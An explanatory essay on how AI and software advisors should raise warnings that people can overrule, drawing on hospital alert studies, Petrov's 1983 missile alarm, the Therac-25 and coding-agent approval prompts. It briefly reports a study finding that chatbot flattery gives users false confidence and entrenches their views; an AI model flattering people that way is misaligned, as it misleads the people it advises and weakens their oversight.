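# Overridable but recorded objections: how an AI advisor should warn, be overruled and leave a record

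## What a recorded objection is, and why a person may overrule it

A recorded objection is a computer system's warning against a particular decision, stored by an organisation along with what the person in charge did about it. That person makes the final decision. Prescribing software in hospitals and credit-rating models in banks already work in roughly this way. They produce a warning or a score, which a doctor or loan officer may set aside. AI systems now give advice in many more kinds of work, and whoever installs one must decide how a person may overrule it and what to keep on file afterwards.

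Suppose a water company uses an AI system to watch its pumping stations. On a Friday in July, the system warns the shift manager against running one of the pumps over the weekend, because vibration at one bearing has risen for six days and two pumps with the same pattern have broken up before. The manager runs it anyway, because a heatwave has nearly emptied the reservoir and mechanics have taken the standby pump apart. On Sunday the pump's casing bursts and injures a technician.

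If the company kept no record, its investigators have a broken pump, perhaps the raw vibration readings, and several people's memories. The manager remembers a vague message, one of dozens that week, while a colleague remembers a clear one. Nobody can establish what the message contained, whether it appeared on the manager's screen, or whether somebody had silenced it days earlier. Rerunning the software on the old readings may give a different answer because the supplier has since updated it. With a record, the investigators can read the warning as it stood on Friday, the readings behind it, and the reason the manager gave. They still do not know whether the manager decided badly, but they can ask why the standby pump was out of service and look up how many earlier vibration warnings had come to nothing.

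### Advisors, stops, overrides and mutes

The water company's software is an AI advisor, a system that gives a warning or recommendation but leaves the decision to a person. The shift manager is the decision-maker, the person with authority to follow or reject the advice. The message about the pump is an objection, which warns against a particular decision and states the risk and the grounds. Calling it an objection doesn't imply anything about whether the software has feelings or beliefs. A smoke detector's alarm is a warning but not an objection, because it responds to smoke rather than to a decision someone is about to make.

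Advisors differ in how forcefully they interrupt. A soft stop interrupts the user, who can dismiss it, sometimes only by giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the user from continuing without someone else's help. Software that imposes a hard stop makes part of the decision itself, so in that case it is no longer simply an advisor. If the pump software could cut the power and the manager could not restore it, the town might have lost its water because of the software's judgement, even if that judgement was wrong.

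An override is a decision to proceed against an objection that the system showed to the decision-maker. Muting a warning stops it from appearing or sounding, for one case or for a period. A manager who overrides is deciding about one objection, shown on the screen with its grounds, while a manager who mutes a pump's vibration alarms on Monday is deciding about warnings that do not exist yet. If the pump then bursts on Sunday, there was no override, and investigators should examine Monday's decision to mute the alarms.

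People who see too many useless warnings develop alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings unread. A reflexive click on "dismiss" leaves the same trace in a computer log as a considered override. Because the system showed the warning, the click counts as an override by definition, even if the person thought no more about the danger than they would have without a warning.

An override record stores the objection, the evidence available at the time, the decision, who made it and why. Many systems log some of this automatically, but a record has an effect only if it reaches someone who can act on it. One way to arrange that is escalation, which means sending the objection to someone other than the decision-maker who received it.

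A missile strike on an Iranian school in late February 2026 shows how little a written warning can achieve when people miss it. The attack killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: people had missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying one of the targets as a school, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information. The case does not test AI objections, because a human wrote the note, but an AI's warning in the same files would have been just as easy to miss.

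### Four outcomes of a warning

A warning may be right or wrong about the danger, and the decision-maker may follow or overrule it.

| | The decision-maker follows the warning | The decision-maker overrules the warning |
|---|---|---|
| **The warning is right** | The organisation avoids the harm and pays for the interruption. | The danger is real and the work goes ahead. Harm may follow, as at the pumping station. |
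| **The warning is wrong** | The organisation stops work, or takes some drastic step, for nothing. | The work goes ahead safely. The override was correct. |

An advisor's positive predictive value is the share of its warnings that concern a real danger. If the pump software gives 200 warnings in a year, and ten of them concern a pump that really would have failed, its positive predictive value is 10 divided by 200, or 5 per cent. A manager who overrules all 200 warnings will be correct 190 times, or 95 per cent of the time, but will leave all ten failing pumps running. A manager who obeys every warning will prevent the ten failures but also shut down 190 sound pumps, which causes problems of its own. Nobody can tell from the number of overrides alone which manager has the better judgement.

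Real cases can be hard to sort into the table. If the manager stops the pump, only an inspection of the bearing can show whether the pump would have burst. Overruling a correct warning can also be the right decision, because an objection usually concerns one risk and the decision-maker has to weigh several. A doctor may knowingly prescribe two drugs that interact badly because the untreated infection is more dangerous, and the pump manager may have been choosing between a risky pump and a hospital without water. Cases like these are a large part of why organisations leave the decision with a person, who may know things the software was never given and has to answer for the whole result.

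People do not always use their freedom to overrule an AI. Defense One (2026) describes a January study by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school on people who worked with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The users spent less and less time checking the results, and they relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". If people on duty behave the same way, permission to overrule will not be enough to make them do so when they should, and they will act on wrong warnings without leaving any entry in the record of overrides.

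The table also omits every danger the advisor didn't warn about. A February paper from Princeton, which Defense One also cites, found that chatbots' flattery gives people false confidence and keeps them stuck in the opinions they already held. An advisor that agrees too readily raises few objections, and a reviewer could mistake the short list for a sign of safe decisions.

### Petrov and the missile alarm of 1983

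Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at Serpukhov-15, the command bunker near Moscow for the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites, reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Later they reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, was a lieutenant colonel in the Air Defence Forces. His job was to watch the system and report an attack up the chain of command, and he judged the alarm false.

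Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would be all-out, so an opening attack of five missiles made no sense. The detection system was new and he did not fully trust it. The message had passed through 30 layers of verification too quickly. Ground radar still showed nothing after several minutes, but this was weaker evidence than it sounds because Soviet land radar could not see missiles beyond the horizon. Investigators afterwards traced the alarm to a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' orbits.

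Petrov said in a 2013 interview that he was never sure at the time that the alarm was an error. But he had reasons for doubt that came from outside the warning system, and together they outweighed what was on the screen. We can't expect much more from an override made under time pressure.

Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but historians disagree about how much depended on him. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear strategy, thought that if officers had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only a couple of minutes to decide and would have retaliated. Pavel Podvig, a scholar of Russian nuclear forces, counts at least three layers of assessment and decision above Petrov's command centre and doubts that Moscow would have fired before there were explosions on Soviet territory. Russia's mission to the United Nations argued in 2006 that a launch required confirmation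 from several systems.

The popular claim that Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log is plausible, but it rests only on his own recollection. By his account, Colonel-General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence units, first praised him and promised a reward, and then he was reprimanded because he had not described the incident in the war diary. Votintsev, who was the first to hear Petrov's report, stated that Petrov's "correct actions" were "duly noted". Both accounts can be true. Petrov has also said that he was neither rewarded nor punished, which fits a reprimand only if he did not count it as punishment.

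A correct override deserves a record as much as a disastrous one does. Accounts differ on whether Petrov told his superiors that night that he thought the alarm was false. If the diary entry was indeed missing, one that gave the time and his reasons could have settled the question.

### The Chinese ship of 2026

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) describe for CNN a false warning that spread much further before anyone rejected it. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to plan an interception.

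Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* recounts the events as CNN reported them. An analyst with a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated as ordinary intelligence. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and established that the identification was wrong. The military called off the operation.

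All of this rests on unnamed sources. Four people told CNN that the military had moved toward an interception, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the ship's manifest originated, answered CNN's request for comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and reports in other outlets relayed CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it. Townhall, an American conservative news site, reproduces posts by Cohen that credit the discovery to unnamed "officials". The outline of the case is credible, but how near it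 came to a war is one anonymous person's opinion.

The missile alarm and the ship report were not strictly objections, because they called for action rather than restraint, but the reasoning about when to overrule is the same. The two cases differ in how much the people involved knew about the origin of the warning. Petrov knew that he was looking at the output of a new satellite system, which was one of his reasons for doubting it. The officers who planned the boarding had a document in the usual format, with no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Until somebody checked where its contents came from, they had little reason to think that there was a machine's judgement to overrule.

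### What a record is for

An organisation may keep override records to change the decision now, to learn later, or to assign responsibility. Each purpose calls for a somewhat different record.

A record can change the current decision if writing it makes the decision-maker stop and think, or if a colleague sees the entry before the work goes ahead. The pump manager who has to type "standby pump in pieces" may think of phoning the mechanics. For this purpose, the record has to be quick to make and has to be made before the harm occurs, but it doesn't have to be kept for years.

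Learning from recorded objections requires many records, including those in which a manager overruled a warning and no harm followed, because only the whole set shows how often the advisor is wrong. It also requires managers to be candid about why they overruled a warning. An entry such as "I did not read it, they are always wrong" is valuable to the engineer who tunes the software.

To assign responsibility for a decision, an organisation needs to know who made it, when, and what was on the screen. For each case, it needs a separate record that nobody could have altered afterwards.

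The purposes conflict most clearly over the reason the decision-maker gives. If a disciplinary panel or a court may later read the entry, the manager has a strong incentive to write something defensible, and the engineer doesn't get a candid answer. Petrov described a similar pressure higher up when he explained why he got no reward. He said the faults in the warning system embarrassed his superiors and the scientists behind it, and rewarding him would have meant punishing them. An honest account of the alarm was useful for repairing the system but unwelcome to anyone who had approved it. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, when Votintsev revealed it.

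Assigning responsibility can also distort the decision itself. A manager who knows that overriding a warning goes on file under their name, while following it does not, may follow a warning they believe is wrong. The record has then made the decision worse, and a reviewer will find no sign of this in the file because no override took place. Every extra field that would help an investigator or analyst also takes time from the person deciding, who may have only minutes in an emergency.

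An organisation can pursue all three purposes at once, but it has to decide which one to compromise when they conflict. If it doesn't, the staff who fill in the record will decide, and they will probably write for the reader who can do them the most harm.

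## Choosing which risks trigger an objection

The organisation must first decide which dangers the advisor should object to. An advisor that warns only when it is nearly certain will miss many real dangers, but if it warns at every faint suspicion, people will stop reading the warnings. The organisation can start with a simple formula that compares the disruption caused by an interruption with the size of the harm, then correct it once people grow tired of warnings.

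### The warning threshold

Let c be the cost of heeding a warning, such as a delay or a second-best drug. Let H be the cost of the harm if the danger is real and the work goes ahead, and let p be the probability that the danger is real. A decision-maker who heeds the warning pays c whether or not there was any danger. If the advisor stays silent, the work goes ahead and the expected harm is p × H. A warning is therefore worth giving when p × H is greater than c, or in other words when

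p > c/H.

If a weekend without the pump costs the water company £2,000 and a burst casing would cost it £100,000, the advisor should warn once the probability of a burst exceeds 2 per cent.

The formula assumes that heeding the warning prevents all the harm. Often it prevents only part, because the substitute drug has its own dangers or the casing has already cracked. If heeding the warning prevents half the harm, the threshold doubles.

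An advisor's warnings can be worth heeding even if most of them are false. Suppose an advisor helps with 10,000 decisions, of which 100 (1 per cent) are dangerous. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 safe ones, so it gives 90 true warnings and 495 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that are true, is 90 divided by 585, or 15.4 per cent.

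If c is 1 and H is 30, the threshold is 3.3 per cent. Without the advisor, people lose 3,000 units from the 100 dangerous decisions. If they heed every warning, they lose 585 units to the interruptions and 300 to the ten dangers the advisor missed, or 885 in total. The advisor saves them 2,115 units, even though more than five of every six warnings are false. It would still break even if the loss from each harm were only 6.5 times the loss from heeding a warning.

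The result depends heavily on how common the danger is. If only 10 of the 10,000 decisions were dangerous, the same advisor would give 9 true warnings and about 500 false ones. Its positive predictive value would fall to 1.8 per cent, below the threshold, and the organisation would be better off without the warnings.

A good average can also hide a bad group of warnings. Suppose one rule in the software produces 300 of the 585 warnings, and only 3 of those 300 are true. Removing the rule saves 300 units of interruption and lets through 90 units of harm, a net gain of 210. The organisation should therefore test each rule against the threshold separately.

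The formula is least reliable for catastrophes. A designer who sets H to an enormous number can justify a warning at almost any probability, and there are too few past disasters to check whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million.

### When people stop reading

So far, every warning has had an attentive reader. Let h be the share of warnings that people act on, and let r be the cost of each interruption, which they pay even when they dismiss the message. The advisor should then warn only when h × (pH − c) is greater than r, which raises the threshold to

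p > c/H + r/(hH).

The smaller h becomes, the larger the second term grows. If people dismiss everything, no danger is probable enough to make another warning worthwhile.

Extra warnings can also reduce h for the warnings people already receive. Suppose that people act on 80 per cent of the 585 warnings in the example, which makes them worth 0.8 × 2,115, or 1,692 units. The organisation then adds 1,000 warnings about a different danger that would do equal harm, each with a 4 per cent chance of being true. Each one passes the 3.3 per cent test, and together they would be worth 200 units if everyone heeded them. But if the additional interruptions cut the share that people act on to 60 per cent, all the warnings together are worth 0.6 × 2,315, or 1,389 units, which is 303 fewer than before.

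Those figures are invented, and few organisations know their value of h. Hospitals come closest to knowing it, because their prescribing software logs its alerts and how doctors responded.

### Override rates in hospitals

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts. Clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of the alerts, depending on the study.

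A high override rate does not always mean that clinicians ignored the advice. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a randomised trial at 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled high blood pressure, a message recommended a drug and a blood test. The doctor had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. The researchers call this a hard stop, but it is a soft stop that requires an answer, because the doctor could clear it without anyone else's approval.

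The message appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times, or 59.6 per cent. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient first. Yet doctors who saw the alerts ordered treatment in line with the recommendation in 49.9 per cent of cases, compared with 34.6 per cent for doctors who did not see them. Some apparently dismissed the message and later did what it recommended. Accepting an alert was not always a deliberate decision either, since in four cases doctors seem to have ordered a drug through it by mistake.

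Prescribers at a large Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 per cent of the 101,492 drug allergy alerts they received in 2023, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). Only 9.7 per cent of the alerts concerned the exact drug in the patient's allergy record, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, often after staff had recorded the allergy.

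Judging by these figures, many of the alerts were probably useless, although a patient who had received a drug before did not necessarily tolerate it. Prescribers also seem to have stopped distinguishing between alerts, since they overrode 98.5 per cent of those about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9 per cent of those about milder ones. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often anticipated the false alerts and picked a meaningless reason for overriding them, such as the default option.

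### Who is at fault when clinicians override

As with the pump managers, the override rate alone does not show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault. A perfect clinician who received the 90 true warnings and 495 false ones would override only the false ones, which are 84.6 per cent of the total. A clinician who overrode the same share at random would dismiss about 76 of the 90 true warnings. Someone has to examine individual cases to tell the two clinicians apart.

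*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 alerts at the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged each alert and the doctor's response separately. Doctors had overridden 92.9 per cent of the alerts. The reviewers considered only 28 alerts (7.3 per cent) clinically appropriate, and they approved of the doctors' response in 92.4 per cent of cases.

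On those figures, the software was at fault. But the doctors, though right nearly all the time, wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts, as one would expect of people who had learned that alerts are usually wrong. The numbers are small, however, and the reviewers often disagreed, especially about the doctors' responses. Park and colleagues also drew their sample from the 20 kinds of alert that doctors overrode most often, so the hospital's alerts as a whole may have been appropriate more often.

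*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports the opposite pattern. Clinicians overrode 78.2 per cent of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers judged only 29.4 per cent of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. The sample over-represented the most frequent overriders, so it may make clinicians in general look worse than they were. Even so, a manager comparing the two override rates would have worried more about the doctors in Seoul, even though most of their overrides were justified.

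Even in the same hospital, clinicians can override one type of alert far more often than another and still be right more often when they do. In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues include, clinicians overrode 97.1 per cent of kidney alerts, and 87.5 per cent of those overrides were appropriate. They overrode only 2.3 per cent of alerts about drugs for elderly patients, but just 14.3 per cent of those overrides were appropriate. Masud and colleagues cite earlier research that linked inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

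The override rate also depends on how researchers count overrides. Park and colleagues had previously used computer logs alone and found a rate of 61.9 per cent at the same hospital. When they read the medical records, they saw that many doctors had cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides accounts for part of the rise to 92.9 per cent.

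### How the Therac-25 taught operators to continue

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which it gave patients massive overdoses that caused deaths and serious injuries. Operators had become used to continuing treatment after an error message, although the messages themselves did not cause the overdoses.

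According to *The Operator Interface*, an account of the machine's controls, operators had to reset the whole machine after a serious fault. After a lesser one, called a treatment pause, they could press the P key, for "proceed", to resume treatment with the same settings. They could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Some messages consisted only of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

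Such faults could occur up to 40 times a day. They typically meant that the patient had not received the full dose, so the operator had reason to resume. Investigating every pause would have delayed the day's treatments, and operators couldn't tell from the number on the screen what to investigate. Pressing P was the sensible response nearly every time, so it had become a habit by the time a message accompanied an overdose.

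Even an operator who read every message could not have told a trivial fault from a deadly one, so more attention would not have solved the problem. This is partly why an objection has to state the risk and the grounds.

### How often people approve an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents write and run software for developers. Before running a command or changing a file, an agent typically asks the developer for permission. This prompt is weaker than an objection because it appears for safe and dangerous actions alike and may not mention any risk.

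Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, accept 93 per cent of the agent's prompts, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 per cent. Users are evidently willing to refuse some things, because they reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

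Most commands are harmless, so a 97 per cent approval rate is as ambiguous as a hospital's override rate. To avoid this ambiguity, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

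Anthropic published these results to support a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. These low stakes can't explain the fall during a session, since they were just as low at the start. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

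Developers admit to similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. The habit was more common among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents (70 per cent) than among those who had not (43 per cent). Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more prompts, but the difference persisted when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour.

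The same drift may affect the review of finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' contributions to public software projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. Comments on the code fell by 22 per cent between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or the agents' code may have improved. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation but had no direct measure of the code's quality.

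Unhelpful prompts encourage people to mute them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed. For example, a prompt may show a routine-looking command to run a setup script but not what the script will do to the user's files. Like the operators of the Therac-25, users who saw such prompts had to choose between continuing without that information and stopping work to investigate.

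### Three levels of warning

An organisation can save its staff's attention for the dangers that need it by giving each risk one of three levels.

| Level | What the decision-maker sees | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent log entry | Nothing. The system stores the prediction for later review. | The probability is below the threshold, or nobody has tested the rule yet. |
| Visible advice | A note on the screen that does not interrupt the work. | The probability is above the threshold, but people can easily reverse the harm or still have time to prevent it. |
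| Formal objection | A message that interrupts, states the risk and the grounds, and requires an answer. | The probability is well above the threshold, the harm is serious or hard to reverse, and the person can act on the message now. |

At the water company, a single high vibration reading would go into the log. Two days of rising vibration would add a note beside the pump's name. Six days of rising vibration, matching the pattern before two earlier breakdowns, would justify an objection if the manager scheduled the pump for the weekend.

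Advice shown as a note takes less attention than an objection, but fewer people act on it. Suppose that people act on 20 per cent of notes and 70 per cent of objections, and that a note takes attention worth 0.02 units and an objection takes attention worth 0.52 units. With c at 1 and H at 30, a note is worth showing when the probability of harm, p, exceeds 3.7 per cent. An objection raises the share of people who act by 50 percentage points and takes an extra 0.5 units of attention, so it is the better choice when 0.5 × (30p − 1) is greater than 0.5, which means p exceeds 6.7 per cent. The calculation should also include the attention an objection takes away from the next one, which is hard to measure.

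Whether a risk warrants an objection also depends on how easily the action can be undone, not just on the probability and severity of harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings or an additional confirmation for actions that are irreversible or hard to recover from. Deleting the only copy of a file would then call for an objection, while editing a file that has a backup might need only a note.

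A formal objection also has to reach the right person at the right moment, or it can get in the way even when it is correct. The blood pressure alert that Samal and colleagues studied appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, often before the consultation had begun. One doctor wrote in the override box, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Others pointed out that a specialist was already managing the patient's condition.

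Most warnings can stay at the lower levels. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues counted more than 51 million alert events in the hospital settings of Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, between January and June 2023 (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). In 92.7 per cent of them, the alert either did not interrupt anyone or did not appear on the screen.

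### Testing warnings silently and retiring bad ones

Every new rule should first run silently, with the system recording each warning it would have given while people work as usual. Reviewers then check a sample of these warnings against what happened. The organisation can then compare the rule's positive predictive value with the threshold and count how many interruptions each person would face in a day.

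During silent testing, nobody acts on the predictions, so the outcomes are a fairer test of them than they would be once people start heeding the warnings. But because nobody is acting on the predictions, reviewers need a way to alert staff if they find a serious danger that people can still prevent.

Samal and colleagues used silent alerts in two ways. Before the trial, they ran the selection rules on patient data to estimate how often the alert would appear. During the trial, the software kept logging alerts for doctors in the comparison group without displaying them, which let the researchers compare similar patients. However, silent testing cannot show how people will respond. The team knew roughly how often the message would appear, but doctors still found it disruptive once it was live.

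After release, a few bad rules can produce much of the alert fatigue. Al Wahsh and colleagues found that 11 of about 1,500 interrupting alerts at Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides, in a count that excluded warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The worst was a reminder that nobody had verified a patient's list of home medicines. It appeared about 303,000 times in six months, and staff took no action 99 per cent of the time. It went off partly because physicians opened the list before pharmacists had finished with it.

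The hospital first ranks its alerts by number of overrides and charts how each number changes over time. A panel of more than 30 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then considers why each alert exists, why people override it and whether it needs more work. If the panel doesn't know an alert well, smaller groups interview the people who receive it and inspect the software behind it.

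Charting overrides over time can reveal a rule that no longer works well even though the software hasn't changed. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about patients who lacked the correct isolation precautions. The technical group found no error in the alert's logic, but the hospital had just ended universal masking for COVID-19, which changed the practice around the alert. Mayo Clinic also expects the people who propose a new alert to report on its value within three months of release, which would catch some of these failures early.

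A high override rate is a reason to investigate a warning, but not enough reason to remove it. If most of the overrides are appropriate, as in Seoul, the organisation should narrow the rule, move it down a level or remove it. If most are inappropriate, as with the outpatient kidney alerts, removing the warning would discard sound advice, so the organisation should instead fix its wording, timing or recipient. Regulations require some of the most overridden alerts at Mayo Clinic, so the hospital can redesign them but not delete them.

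*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that automatically retires a warning after a user has approved the prompt 50 times treats every approval as a judgement that the action was safe, so the people who had stopped reading would lose their warnings first. Because retiring a warning removes it for everyone, a person should approve each retirement after looking at a sample of cases, and record the date and reason in the log.

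## Setting how much effort an override takes

When a warning is serious enough to interrupt someone, the organisation has to decide how much work that person must do to override it. Some systems require only one click, while others require a colleague's agreement. Extra effort stops some people from dismissing a real danger, but it also slows down people who are right to proceed.

### Five ways to override a warning

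| How the decision-maker proceeds | What it gains | What it costs | Which decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss with one click | Almost no delay | People can dismiss the warning unread, and the log doesn't show why. | Urgent ones, or those that people can easily undo |
| Pick a reason from a list | Answers that an analyst can count | People learn to click the first option. | Frequent ones with a few common reasons for proceeding |
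| Write a reason | Explanations that nobody anticipated, and perhaps a pause for thought | It takes longer, and busy people type filler. | Those that risk serious harm but leave a minute or two to spare |
| Obtain a second person's approval | A fresh judgement from someone who may know more | Both people lose time, and the work waits. | Those that are hard to reverse and can wait for an answer |
| Hard stop with no approver | Protection even against a determined or distracted user | It blocks every legitimate exception. | Those with practically no legitimate exceptions |

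*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, a review by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), counts the last two designs as hard stops, because the user cannot proceed alone in either. The first three are soft stops.

At the water company, a manager who wants to run a vibrating pump for a ten-minute test could dismiss the warning with a click, since anyone can switch the pump off. Running it all weekend might require a written reason and a call to the duty engineer. If a mechanic has opened the casing and has their hands inside, the software should block the pump from starting.

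Some decisions are urgent enough to need a quick override but irreversible enough to justify a slower one. In an emergency, a doctor may have to give a drug within minutes, although it can't be taken back. In such cases the software can let the person proceed at once, then ask a colleague to review the decision immediately afterwards, while there may still be time to treat a bad reaction.

### A near-hard stop in Philadelphia

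In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a nearly hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, which ran the hospitals, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

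The researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them resident physicians, into two groups. When clinicians in the first group ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both at once, they saw a message that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they could get around this by entering that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned clinicians about the combination, as was usual at the hospitals.

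The analysis covered 342 alerts over six months. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 per cent) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5 per cent) in the control group.

But the alert also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because of these cases. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed, while HealthExec quotes Strom as saying the intervention "later caused harm". The two accounts may differ only over whether delaying necessary treatment counts as harm.

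The same board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be unethical. The board let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers watched for harm to patients.

If clinicians in the near-hard-stop group had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The stronger alert changed roughly 85 decisions, with one known delay for every 21 of them. Whether the benefit outweighs the delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which cannot be determined from the ten-minute measure. Under that measure, a clinician giving up on a necessary drug also counts as a success.

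Doctors could override the near-hard stop on screen for only one medical reason, although about 300 of the hospitals' patients received both drugs each year, some of them for good reasons. A longer list of valid exceptions might have prevented some of the delays. Messaging the pharmacist whenever a blocked order remained unresolved after an hour might also have prevented some, because the patient's treatment would not have depended on a busy doctor remembering to phone.

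### Later evidence on hard and soft stops

Later research doesn't show that an alert has to block people to be effective. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, including Strom's, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. All four studies of alerts that required no response found an improvement, as did eight of the 12 randomised trials of alerts that interrupted the prescriber. The comparison is weak, though, because none of those four studies was a randomised trial, and most of the 69 fell short of the reviewers' quality standards. Most also didn't measure whether patients fared better.

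Staff seem to tolerate hard stops better when they are rare. In a review by Powers and colleagues, quoted by TechTarget, one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of a hard stop to how rarely it appeared. The reviewers also warned that hard stops are more likely to have unintended consequences when designers don't test them with users.

### When extra effort is worth it

The warning threshold from the previous section can be adapted to overrides. Suppose an extra step deters a share s of all overrides, right and wrong alike, and costs t in time whenever someone faces it. Let p now be the share of overridden warnings that concern a real danger, with H and c still standing for the cost of the harm and the cost of heeding a warning. The step is worth adding when

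s × (pH − c) > t.

In the earlier example, c was 1 and H was 30. If people override at random, 15.4 per cent of the warnings they override are true, and pH − c is 3.6. A step that deters half of the overrides then gains 1.8 units per override, minus the time it takes. But if people already choose well, so that only 2 per cent of the warnings they override are true, pH − c is −0.4, and the step causes a net loss even if it takes no time.

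Making overrides take more effort therefore cannot make up for a poor alert, and it helps little when people already override sensibly. At the emergency department in Seoul, doctors were wrong in only about 4 per cent of their overrides. That is barely above 3.3 per cent, the rate at which deterring overrides starts to do more good than harm under the invented values used here.

The formula assumes that the step deters good and bad overrides equally. A better step would deter bad ones more, and asking for a reason is meant to do this. Someone with a good reason can give it quickly, but someone who dismissed the warning by reflex has to stop and think of one.

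### What people enter when software asks for a reason

In practice, many people enter whatever will close the window. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues examined 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022). The software asked doctors to choose a reason from a menu. In 37.7 per cent of cases they chose "no override reason selected", and in another 43.3 per cent "physician approved override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. Doctors added their own text to fewer than one override in 200, and 68 per cent of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

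An override can be right even if the reason entered for it is filler. Two clinical pharmacists reviewed 307 of the overridden alerts in the Saudi hospitals and judged that doctors had been right to override 79.5 per cent of them. A doctor may know why an alert is irrelevant and see no point in explaining it repeatedly.

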